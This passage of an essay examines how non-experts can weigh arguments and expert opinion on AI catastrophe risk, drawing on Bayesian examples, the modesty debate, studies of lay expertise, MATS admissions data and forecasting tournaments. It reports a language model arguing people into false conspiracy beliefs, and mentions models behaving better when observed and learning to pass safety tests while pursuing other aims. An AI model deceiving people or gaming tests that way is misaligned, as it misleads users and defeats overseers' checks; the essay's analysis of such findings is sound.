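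If the expert endorses the argument, the chance that it is good rises to (0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 0.84, and belief in the claim rises to 0.70. If the expert declines to endorse it, the chance falls to 0.2 and belief in the claim falls to 0.32. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| What the reader knows about the argument | Expert endorses it | No word from the expert | Expert declines |
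|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly good | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It seems good | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| It seems bad | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Nothing (has not read it) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Someone who asks the expert without reading the argument learns more than someone who reads it and asks nobody. Reading still helps, because after an endorsement, belief should be 0.70 if the argument also seemed good and 0.56 if it seemed bad.

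These figures assume that, for arguments of the same quality, the reader's errors and the expert's are independent. For example, a bad argument that fools the reader is no more likely than other bad arguments to fool the expert. This is false if both have read the same few essays and share the same blind spots. If the expert endorses 60 per cent of the bad arguments that fool the reader and 10 per cent of other bad arguments, the overall rate for bad arguments is still 30 per cent, but an endorsement raises the reader's belief from 0.58 to only 0.63.

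### When bad arguments sound as good as sound ones

Real readers do not know how often bad arguments seem good to them, and on an unfamiliar subject it may be almost as often as good ones do. Goldman distinguishes two ways in which a novice might benefit from hearing an expert argue. The novice might directly become justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. Or the novice might indirectly infer from the expert's performance that this expert knows more than the rival and is therefore more likely to be right. Only a novice who gains the direct kind of justification is in Arthur's position. Someone who watches a debate about AI and concludes that one side had better answers has probably made the indirect inference, which is a judgment about the person.

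Coached answers are most likely where people pay well for a convincing manner. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, makes this point about adversarial court systems, and it applies equally to anyone who debates AI for a living.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander drew a more drastic conclusion in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revision of ancient history and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and the replies to them, and each seemed obviously correct too. He decided that his feeling of being convinced was worthless on such subjects and that he would accept what professors of archaeology said. If bad arguments seem good to a reader as often as good ones do, as they did to Alexander, then in the worked example an argument that seems good should leave the reader's belief at 0.5, and only the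 expert's opinion can change it.

Alexander thinks some of this helplessness is healthy. Nobody had given him a coherent argument against Bostrom's claim that we may be living in a computer simulation, but he had never met anyone who fully accepted it, and he thought this reluctance was commendable even in the smartest people he knew. The argument for an AI catastrophe also moves by plausible steps to an alarming conclusion, so someone who cannot refute it might reasonably set it aside for the same reason.

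Experiments have found evidence of the weakness Alexander describes. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue with them for or against it. In the first of four experiments, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. It rated 26.5 per cent of the checkable claims in favour of the theories as clearly false, compared with 11.8 per cent of those against. Participants nevertheless rated the arguments in favour as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84.

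Other results in the study are more encouraging. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against their theory, but in only 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate claims. Arguments for the theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 11.0. Much of the false side's persuasive power had evidently come from false factual claims, which readers can check. The remaining 4.6 points presumably came mostly from accurate facts chosen to mislead, which are harder to catch.

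Participants who had heard arguments for a theory later learned that the model had misled them and read rebuttals of its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory then fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. Nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the rebuttals and how much from learning of the deception, so the result is only weak evidence that good arguments win in the end.

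Alexander's policy also has a drawback, because someone who ignores every convincing argument can learn only from experts, and experts disagree about AI risk. But most readers can judge some questions better than others. Someone who cannot assess a claim about neural networks may still notice that a conclusion is stronger than its premises justify. Readers can also test themselves by reading the best case for something they know to be false. If it seems as convincing as the case for AI catastrophe, they should give little weight to the fact that they find the latter convincing.

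### What experts know but never write down

Yudkowsky's equation also fails when the expert knows something that the argument leaves out. The truth of the claim then affects the expert's belief through that knowledge as well as through the argument, so even a reader who knows that the argument is good should take the expert's opinion into account. Suppose the expert in the worked example endorses good arguments with probability 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.7 when it is false. The expert still endorses nine good arguments in ten, but an endorsement raises this reader's belief in the claim from 0.80 to 0.84, and a refusal lowers it to 0.40.

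The philosopher Kelly (2006) agrees that other people's beliefs deserve considerable weight when they rest on evidence we lack. He thinks this changes once both sides have the same evidence. He imagines a student who has studied every argument about a puzzle on which philosophers are evenly split. In another possible world, the arguments are the same, but everyone who has studied them happens to favour one side. Kelly finds it extremely dubious that the student should reach a different conclusion in that world.

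This is right for a student who judges the arguments perfectly. A student who might misjudge them has some reason to care that everyone else reached the same conclusion, at least if they did so independently. Kelly accepts that people are very fallible about what their evidence supports, but holds that who is being reasonable typically depends on who has judged it correctly. That doesn't help a reader who cannot tell who has judged it correctly.

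Some knowledge in AI is unwritten. People who train large models learn which kinds of result tend to vanish when someone repeats the experiment, and companies keep many findings secret. But such knowledge comes from practice, and nobody has practice with systems able to overpower humanity. An experienced researcher's unexplained suspicion that an experiment will not replicate deserves real weight, but their unexplained confidence that AI will never threaten humanity deserves much less. Critics can also ask the expert what the argument has missed. If the expert answers, everyone else can examine the answer. An expert who repeatedly cannot answer probably has less hidden knowledge than their reputation suggests.

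### Arguments that spread because they persuade

People pass on the arguments that convinced them, so a reader mostly sees arguments that have already persuaded many others. This makes persuasiveness weaker evidence of quality. For example, every author might write five versions of an argument and post one that appeals to ordinary readers. If each version independently has a 0.4 chance of seeming good to the reader when the argument is bad, and a 0.7 chance when it is good, the chance that at least one version seems good is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 0.92, for a bad argument and 1 − 0.3⁵, or more than 0.99, for a good one. A post that seems good should then raise the reader's belief that the argument is good only from 0.50 to 0.52. An expert's endorsement would raise it further, to 0.66, unless the author also chose the version to appeal to experts. Language models make it easy to produce many versions.

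An argument can also look strong because nobody has published a reply yet. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives the example of some authors in the early and mid-2000s who predicted a fast take-off, in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. According to the post, very high confidence in this was unreasonable because they had not addressed many possible arguments for a slower take-off. When such arguments were published later, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to the slower view, though the post does not claim that there is now a consensus against fast take-off. A reader in 2005 who found no flaw in the published case could not have weighed it against these later objections.

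This problem affects both sides. The reply that people can always unplug a dangerous computer is easy to remember and repeat, and it reaches far more people than careful sceptical work such as Thorstad's. Selection also affects who becomes an expert, since people who find the case for catastrophe convincing are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Readers can partly correct for this by looking for the best reply to an argument before deciding how strong the argument is, and by asking whether they would have come across it even if it were bad.

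### The dispute over modesty

If readers misjudge arguments so easily, perhaps they should hardly rely on their own judgment. The rationalist community around LessWrong argued about this in 2017. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, holds that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person, and much less than the view of experts.

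Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They share all their reasons, but Adam still thinks a tree is an oak with probability 0.8 and Beatrice with probability 0.4. An onlooker who knows only these numbers should average them and say 0.6. Over thousands of similar trees, the onlooker would be more accurate than someone who always leaned towards Adam or towards Beatrice. Adam knows everything the onlooker knows, so Lewis concludes that he should say 0.6 as well. Averaging more people's guesses helps more. If 100 people make independent and unbiased guesses, their average will typically have a tenth of one person's error. Lewis compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, because anyone who can read the clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial.

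In the worked example, the reader's impression of the argument makes the difference between 0.56 and 0.70 even after the expert has endorsed it. Lewis's sundial comparison is accurate only when bad arguments seem good to the reader almost as often as good ones do.

Lewis also argues that a person's stated probability already includes all the reasons behind it, so considering those reasons again would count them twice. On this view the judgment screens off the argument, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's claim. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, finds the same premise behind an academic version of the view that equals deserve equal weight, and rejects it. If someone handles the evidence correctly and sees an equally capable colleague misapply it, the mistake seems a good reason to trust the colleague less on this question, but one cannot draw that inference under the equal-weight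 view. Weatherson adds that the view needs some restriction, since otherwise two people who made the same irrational judgment could each treat the other's agreement as a reason to keep it.

Yudkowsky attacked modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, proposes asking whether anyone who could correct a mistake would gain from doing so. An investor who spots an error in the price of a large company's shares can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trades remove the error, so an amateur who thinks the price is wrong is almost certainly mistaken. The governors of the Bank of Japan, however, earned no bonus if the economy grew, and outsiders who knew that the bank was creating too little money could not profit by changing its policy. A mistake there could last for years, so Yudkowsky did not think it absurd to believe the economics bloggers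 who said the bank was making one. The bank later changed its policy, and the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3 per cent.

Yudkowsky calls the example cherry-picked, and Lewis points out that Yudkowsky got the argument from a recognised authority. One growth figure is also thin evidence about monetary policy. But the question about incentives is worth asking about AI. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 plenty of researchers worked on making AI more capable and almost none on making its goals safe. If academics had little to gain from studying the danger, their neglect of it was weak evidence that there was nothing to study.

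When someone finds a bias in the experts, Lewis asks, "How are you better?" Amateur economists may have the same political biases as professionals and know less economics. He thinks Yudkowsky's position holds only if expert groups are often bad enough for a sensible outsider to do better, and outsiders can tell when this is so. In his experience, people with a reputation for being right against the consensus are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than not, though he credits the rationalists with one big success, on AI. A reviewer of *Inadequate Equilibria* similarly argues that people who claim to see failures in expert groups should have decent evidence that their own judgment is better than average.

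Yudkowsky also argues in the book that modesty would lead to absurd results if people applied it consistently. Dreamers usually believe they are awake. If about a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, and people must judge their reliability only by the broad group they belong to, then every reader should now assign a one-third probability to being asleep. Similarly, someone who gives everyone's opinion equal weight should apparently believe in God, because most people do.

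Lewis avoids these conclusions by weighing opinions according to how reliable and independent he thinks they are. For instance, he gives the existence of God a probability of about 0.1, largely because most believers did not reach their belief independently. But he must then judge for himself which people are reliable and which opinions are independent, and he admits that in difficult cases this comes close to judging the question itself.

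On AI risk, a modest reader must first decide whether the relevant experts are machine learning researchers, safety researchers, philosophers or forecasters. Lewis's rule of thumb is to believe the relevant experts if they agree and otherwise to have little confidence in any answer. Since they disagree about how likely catastrophe is, a modest reader should adopt neither Yampolskiy's extreme estimate nor LeCun's.

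The two sides are closer on what people should say in public. Lewis distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights", based on the arguments as they see them, from the credence they hold after taking other people's views into account. He thinks the first is usually more useful to publish, because publishing the second leads others to count the same opinion twice. Suppose Adam starts at 0.8, and Beatrice and Charlie both start at 0.4. If Beatrice averages her credence with Adam's and publishes 0.6, and Charlie then averages her new figure with Adam's and his own, he gets 0.6. The average of the three original opinions is 0.53. Lewis also warns that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything new. Even on his view, the forum post's author may argue as forcefully as the reasons allow and deserves a reply, while privately admitting that the experts are more likely to be right.

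In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the last chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky calls both modesty and immodesty bad rules, because people who follow either are liable to overcorrect. He would rather people think about the details of the problem than about how impressive they are.

### Checking an AI risk argument step by step

Lewis mentions a compromise that suits AI risk well. Readers can work out for themselves which considerations are relevant to a question and how they fit together, and defer to experts on how strong each one is. His example is an old mistake about space travel. Astronomers agreed with the early rocket scientists on the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they were the wrong people to ask whether anyone could produce it, because they knew little about that.

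To use this method on the forum post, a reader first writes out its argument in steps. The post claims only that safety tests may pass a dangerous system, so the argument works if each step could happen. To judge how likely a catastrophe is, though, the reader has to ask whether each step will happen. A reader needs no technical knowledge to check whether an author has slipped from "could" to "will" without giving a further reason.

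| Step | What a reader can check alone | Where to look for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reward behaviour that looks good to the trainers | Whether the companies' own published descriptions say so | Usually nowhere else |
| Some capable system will learn to look good while pursuing something else | Whether the experiments cited exist and found what the author says they found | People who run such experiments, especially any whose results went against their own expectations |
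| The usual tests will not reveal it | Whether the tests look only at behaviour, since such tests cannot distinguish two systems that behave identically in them | People who design tests, and people who have tried to defeat them |
| The system will go on to cause a catastrophe | Whether the author has shown that it would seek enough power to do so, or only that power would be useful to it | Forecasters with good records, and independent experts who disagree about the danger |

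Checking sources is dull but worthwhile, as the experiment on conspiracy theories suggests. An error like the one in Field's abstract takes only a few minutes to find. The reader should then find the strongest published objection to each step of the argument and see whether the author has answered it. If the objection is too technical to judge, the reader can still use Goldman's test of whether one side keeps leaving rebuttals unanswered.

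For whatever remains, the safest premises are those that both sides accept. Where they disagree, the reader should ask which experts have been able to test their opinions on that step. Lewis suggests that an author with a new argument show it to the same experts and see how much they change their minds. If they barely do, the argument is probably weaker than its author thought.

The reader can then combine the steps by multiplying their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. Someone who has checked the first step might put it at 0.95 and use experts' estimates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 for the others. The product, about 0.06, is the probability that events will follow the path the post describes. A catastrophe could also happen in other ways. Raising the first step to 1 would barely change the product, whereas raising the last from 0.2 to 0.4 would double it.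 The steps a reader can check alone are often the ones people dispute least, so the answer depends mainly on whose estimates the reader trusts for the others.

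## Recognising skill learned without a degree

For the harder steps of an AI risk argument, a reader might want estimates from some people who taught themselves the subject by running experiments on models, or by talking for years with people who do. Other self-taught people have picked up only the vocabulary, and an outsider may not be able to tell the two groups apart.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans propose a way to decide who should take part in technical decisions. They argue that researchers in their field had shown that people without scientific qualifications sometimes know things scientists need, but had not explained how far participation should extend. They call this the problem of extension. A society that listens only to certified scientists will miss useful knowledge, but if it treats everybody as an expert, the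 word loses its meaning.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins and Evans start from the experience of sociologists who study scientists. These sociologists begin with no expertise in the science. After enough time among the scientists, some gain interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without doing its work. Very few gain contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

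Neither ability requires a certificate. In a specialised dispute, perhaps a dozen scientists understand the issue well enough to settle it. They hold the same degrees as thousands of colleagues who could not, but they have done the relevant experiments or theoretical work. Collins and Evans conclude that experience should also qualify people without degrees, such as the Cumbrian sheep farmers who understood their hills and flocks better than the government scientists who came after the Chernobyl disaster. By the same rule, scientists have no special standing outside their specialism. A professor of computer vision who has never studied safety tests would count as an ordinary citizen in a debate about whether those tests work.

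The rule can let in unlikely people. When Jacques Benveniste claimed that water keeps a memory of substances no longer in it, scientists brought in stage magicians, who know more about trickery than biologists do. Collins and Evans think this can be reasonable, as long as the scientists do not leave the whole decision to the magicians. Someone who learned at home to trick chatbots into breaking their rules may have an equally relevant skill.

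The rule also keeps people out. In 1984, the British electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that this should convince anybody. Other experts pointed out that the track ended at the point of impact, so there were no rails beyond it that might have pierced the flask, and that the flask's wagon had no wheels, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. Few viewers could have known that these details mattered. People who watch a video of an AI system refusing a dangerous request are in much the same position.

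Experience alone does not make someone an expert. Everyone has long experience of lying in bed, but nobody becomes an expert at it, because there is nothing to learn. Collins and Evans also exclude astrologers, who do master a difficult skill, because that skill is not continuous with what scientists know. They admit they have little more to say about which fields qualify, which leaves a serious gap for AI risk. Someone who has argued about AI takeover for ten years has certainly learned something. Their knowledge of how training shapes behaviour is continuous with machine learning, but there is no established science of what a system far more capable than people would do.

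### The imitation game

Collins spent much of the decade from the mid-1990s among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. He could not do their calculations or build their equipment. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the larger detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish conceded that the change could introduce new noise, though not of a fundamental kind. In his write-up, Collins challenges readers to think of a reply to Barish before reading his, because a clear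 explanation of a science can make people think they understand it when they do not.

In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) tested whether he could pass for a physicist with an imitation game, a version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers without names and tried to identify the real specialist. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins.

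The conditions helped Collins. He and Evans acknowledge that the rules banned mathematical questions and that the answers needed editing to remove stylistic clues. In 2015, Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more people. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Score from gravitational-wave physicists | Score from ordinary social scientists |
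|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The groups are tiny, so small gaps mean little. Still, when specialists did the marking, the astronomers scored much closer to the social scientists than to their own colleagues. A degree in a neighbouring subject apparently helped little with these questions. The right-hand column shows that markers without expertise gave everyone nearly the same score, so novices can use the game only if they already have experts to act as judges.

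Fluency also goes out of date. Collins was sure that the physicists had given a wrong answer about why a detector might be put underground, then discovered that his own explanation was ten years old. He had also lost some of his sense of whom to take seriously, which takes years to acquire. In 1996, Joe Weber published a paper that looked respectable. His earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had caused a long controversy. When Collins asked physicists about the paper, he found that none of them had read it because they no longer trusted Weber.

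A self-taught person who passed an imitation game on AI risk would show that they understood the debate, but not that anyone in it is right, since a trained astrologer could presumably pass one on astrology. Collins and Evans also do not think that fluency always entitles a person to a say in decisions. In their view, Collins's own fluency did not entitle him to take part in the technical decisions of gravitational-wave physics.

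### How AIDS activists gained a say in drug trials

American AIDS activists acquired this kind of fluency in the late 1980s and used it to change medical research. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes those who focused on clinical trials, which test whether new drugs are safe and effective.

Most of the leading AIDS activists began as novices in science. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP, a protest group. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers about a single treatment and read it about ten times before it made sense. Activists often started with the plan for one trial and worked back to how the drug acted, the biology of the virus and the system for approving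 drugs.

The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for a talk as inaccurate as Harrington's first one, but he later came to regard Harrington as an important contributor. Once activists could discuss the science, researchers felt bound by their professional norms to consider their arguments. When Lein turned up to meetings with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, researchers assumed she knew nothing until she spoke.

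One of the activists' main criticisms was of the rules on who could join a trial. Researchers wanted patients who were as alike as possible and took no other drugs, because this makes the results easier to interpret. Terry Sutton hoped an experimental drug would stop an infection from blinding him, but he could not join the trial because he had already taken another drug for the infection. Activists argued that such rules defeated their own purpose. Some trials could not recruit enough people. In others, patients lied to get in or secretly took other medicines, so the data were not clean anyway.

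Some doctors already held similar views. In 1983, Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups, from "pragmatic" ones, which resemble ordinary medical practice. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, explained the distinction to his readers. With allies in medicine and statistics, the activists won broader entry criteria, more varied participants and permission for patients to take other medicines during a trial. Some became full voting members of the government committees that oversaw AIDS drug development.

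The activists had leverage as well as arguments. Over 1,000 people protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and as many protested at the National Institutes of Health in 1990. Trials also need patients who will enrol and follow the rules, and the activists convinced researchers that they spoke for those patients. Researchers who ignored them risked having nobody to study. The activists wanted the trials to go ahead too, so both sides had a reason to agree. It is hard to know how much the same criticisms would have achieved without this leverage.

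Success created a new divide between what Epstein, following an earlier study, calls "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. The leaders who sat on committees began to think more like researchers. As hopes of a quick cure faded, some who had attacked fastidious trials began to want them. Other activists suspected these leaders of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent. One activist, who later trained as a doctor, told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Organisations in several cities split, partly because some people resented white men's better access to officials.

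### How self-taught AI researchers differ from the activists

People who teach themselves AI safety can likewise start from a single paper, then learn whatever they need to understand it. Their criticism will probably have more effect if it bears on a dispute specialists are already having, as the activists' criticism of trials did.

But the activists knew firsthand things that researchers did not, such as which trial rules patients broke and why. This made their criticism useful even to people who cared only about the data. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so no one has comparable knowledge, with or without a degree. Independent critics of AI also have much less leverage than the activists did, because a drug trial fails if patients stay away, while an AI company can train its next model without the critics' help.

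Self-taught AI researchers can run their own experiments. Someone with programming skills and a modest budget can download an open model, train it to misbehave in some small way and see whether a safety test catches it. Researchers can gain contributory expertise on existing models this way, and prove it with work that others can check. They cannot do the same with models that companies keep private.

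### Replications, code and work tests

A newcomer might show skill by replicating a published experiment in which a model behaves better when it appears to be under observation. Running the original code is weak evidence of skill, because it may take little more than following instructions. Rebuilding the experiment from the written description is harder, since papers leave out details. If the result differs, the newcomer has to work out whether the cause is a mistake, chance or a flaw in the original. Repeating the experiment on another model also helps others see whether the finding was peculiar to one system. Perhaps the most convincing evidence of skill is a failed replication with an explanation that the original authors accept.

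Published code lets strangers see how someone works. But language models can now write working programs, so tidy code no longer proves that its owner wrote or even understands it. A specialist can check by asking why the owner made particular choices, much as Collins asked Barish about the prototype.

Work tests give every applicant the same task. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, uses several. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes a five-hour research-engineering task for applicants to a group that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. In another test, about 394 applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists the possible grades, including "Cheated" for people who misused AI tools. About 82 others took a policy-writing test.

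A test can also measure the wrong thing. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, coding-test scores reflected something that evaluators valued in applicants but that did not translate into research-engineering output during the fellowship. The test may still be useful, because MATS could observe output only from the people it admitted. If nearly all of them code well, the remaining differences in their scores may not matter much.

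### Whether fellowships become new credentials

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that about 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers, which is between 5 and 6 per cent. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest against set criteria, and mentors ranked those who got through. The programme grew from 98 fellows and 57 mentors in 2025 (MATS's *Summer 2025*) to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in 2026 (MATS's *Summer 2026*).

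MATS says it welcomes talented people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook", and it does admit many people without doctorates. It reported that 10 per cent of participants in winter 2023–24 had a doctorate and 48 per cent were still studying for a degree. In the survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40 per cent of respondents, a master's for 40 per cent and a doctorate for 20 per cent. These figures are older than the admissions data, but they add up to 100 per cent, so hardly any respondents can have lacked a degree. The fellowship seems to have widened access for graduates more than for people who never went to university.

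In 2026, MATS reported that it had 527 alumni and that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. This doesn't show that the fellowship got them their jobs, since MATS chooses people who are already skilled and keen to do this work. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 people who had stayed on for further research. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and 17 per cent had not found a job. It also found that 22 per cent were pursuing a doctorate, so some fellows went on to seek the usual credential.

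A place at MATS is a credential, and alumni use it as one. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about what they had gained, the most common answer was greater skill, with 32 mentions, but 30 alumni named a stronger résumé and 21 named a reference from their mentor. The survey is unreliable on where alumni work, because its figures would put 94 per cent of one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent of the same cohort at leading AI companies.

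The new MATS credential takes less time and money to earn than a doctorate, since the first phase lasts about three months and comes with a stipend. It is also weaker evidence of skill, because much of it reflects the selectors' view that someone was promising. Not having the credential is even less informative. Suppose that 300 of the 2,200 applicants could do excellent work and that all 120 offers went to people in that group. The 2,080 rejected applicants would still include 180 of the 300, so a rejection should lower the chance that someone is excellent only from about 14 to 9 per cent.

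MATS also asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely each ranking matched a reference order. Mentors later ranked 15.1 per cent of the closest-matching fifth of applicants as people they might take, compared with 3.8 per cent of the fifth who matched least. The number of AI safety programmes and similar activities that applicants listed predicted almost nothing. Close agreement may show that someone has studied the subject, and the correlation does not prove that mentors favoured people for agreeing. But MATS calls the question an effective screen and recommends keeping it. If selectors use it that way, they may turn away capable people who think the field worries about the wrong risks, and a place at MATS would then partly indicate agreement with the reference order.

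### What each demonstration proves

| Demonstration | Good evidence that the person | Says little about |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent conversation with specialists | Understands the field's methods and arguments | Whether they can do the work |
| Replication from a written description | Can carry out an experiment and find out what went wrong | Whether they choose worthwhile experiments |
| Published code | Can produce a program that works | How much of it they wrote or understand |
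| Work test | Can do a set task in a few hours | Persistence and original ideas |
| Place in a fellowship | Impressed the selectors | What they achieved afterwards |
| Detailed reference from a mentor | Worked well over several months | How they would do with a mentor who disagreed with them |

An employer who can judge a fellow's work learns little more from the name of the programme, much as a reader who can follow a good argument gains little from knowing that an authority made it.

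If the forum post's unknown author replicated the experiment on observed models, readers would have good reason to trust the author on how such models behave. The result would support the claim that a system can learn to look good in tests, but not the author's estimate of how likely such a system is to disempower humanity. Hinton and LeCun disagree about that risk, even though both have done technical work far beyond any replication.

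A work test for judgment about catastrophe would need correct answers to mark against, and nobody has them. The closest thing to such a test in the MATS application is the ranking of AI risks, but its reference order is a matter of opinion.

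## Scoring past predictions, including those of pseudonymous writers

Nobody can score a forecast about human extinction, but many smaller questions about AI are settled within a year or two. Anyone who forecasts them leaves a track record that others can check, and Goldman thought such a record might be the best evidence of expertise a novice can have.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock faced a puzzle much like the one about LeCun and Russell. Highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock went on to collect forecasts and score them. An American intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026),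 it demonstrated that systematic scoring can identify people who do substantially better than a baseline. The best of them became known as superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, considers only people who have forecast on at least 100 questions, according to its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*.

### The Brier score

A forecaster gives each event a probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the two:

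Brier score = [(forecast₁ − outcome₁)² + … + (forecastₙ − outcomeₙ)²] ÷ n

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

In this invented example, a professor of machine learning and a pseudonymous writer answer the same five questions.

| Question | Outcome | Professor | Squared gap | Writer | Squared gap |
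|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Mean | | | **0.302** | | **0.132** |

The writer scores much better than the professor, who would have done better by answering 0.5 every time. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the professor's answer of 0.2 on question 4 accounts for more than two-fifths of the professor's total.

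Forecasters also have no reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks an event 70 per cent likely and says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Any other number gives a higher, and so worse, expected score. Saying 1, for example, gives 0.30.

Scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions, since anybody can score close to 0 by forecasting that the sun will rise. Even then, the comparison can mislead if the questions are closely related. Suppose all five questions ask whether AI systems will reach some benchmark score by the end of the year, with higher bars in questions 3 and 5. The writer gave a higher probability than the professor on every question. Had AI advanced more slowly and missed all five bars, the professor would have done better, scoring 0.062 to the writer's 0.292. The pace of AI progress determined who scored better, so the five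 questions were close to being a single test.

How much a reader should learn from the result depends on whether the questions were independent. If they were, the writer's forecasts gave the actual set of outcomes a probability of about 0.106 and the professor's gave it about 0.019, which favours the writer by more than five to one. If there was really only one question, and the writer gave its actual outcome a probability of about 0.6 and the professor about 0.3, the result favours the writer by only two to one.

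### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity. In four stages, the participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuading others.

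Since nobody could mark a forecast for 2100, the organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted it best scored highest. The institute's summary of the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, gives these median forecasts:

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
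| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely. Little of this gap came from different views about when powerful AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' estimate was still six times as high.

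Four months of argument barely moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are in less danger of being proved embarrassingly wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Another, more charitable explanation is that someone may expect the same next two years as everybody else and still think that a much more capable system would be deadly.

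The experts were also an unusual group. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to figures in the full report showing that 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Only 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction by 2100, so their estimate of 3 per cent is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

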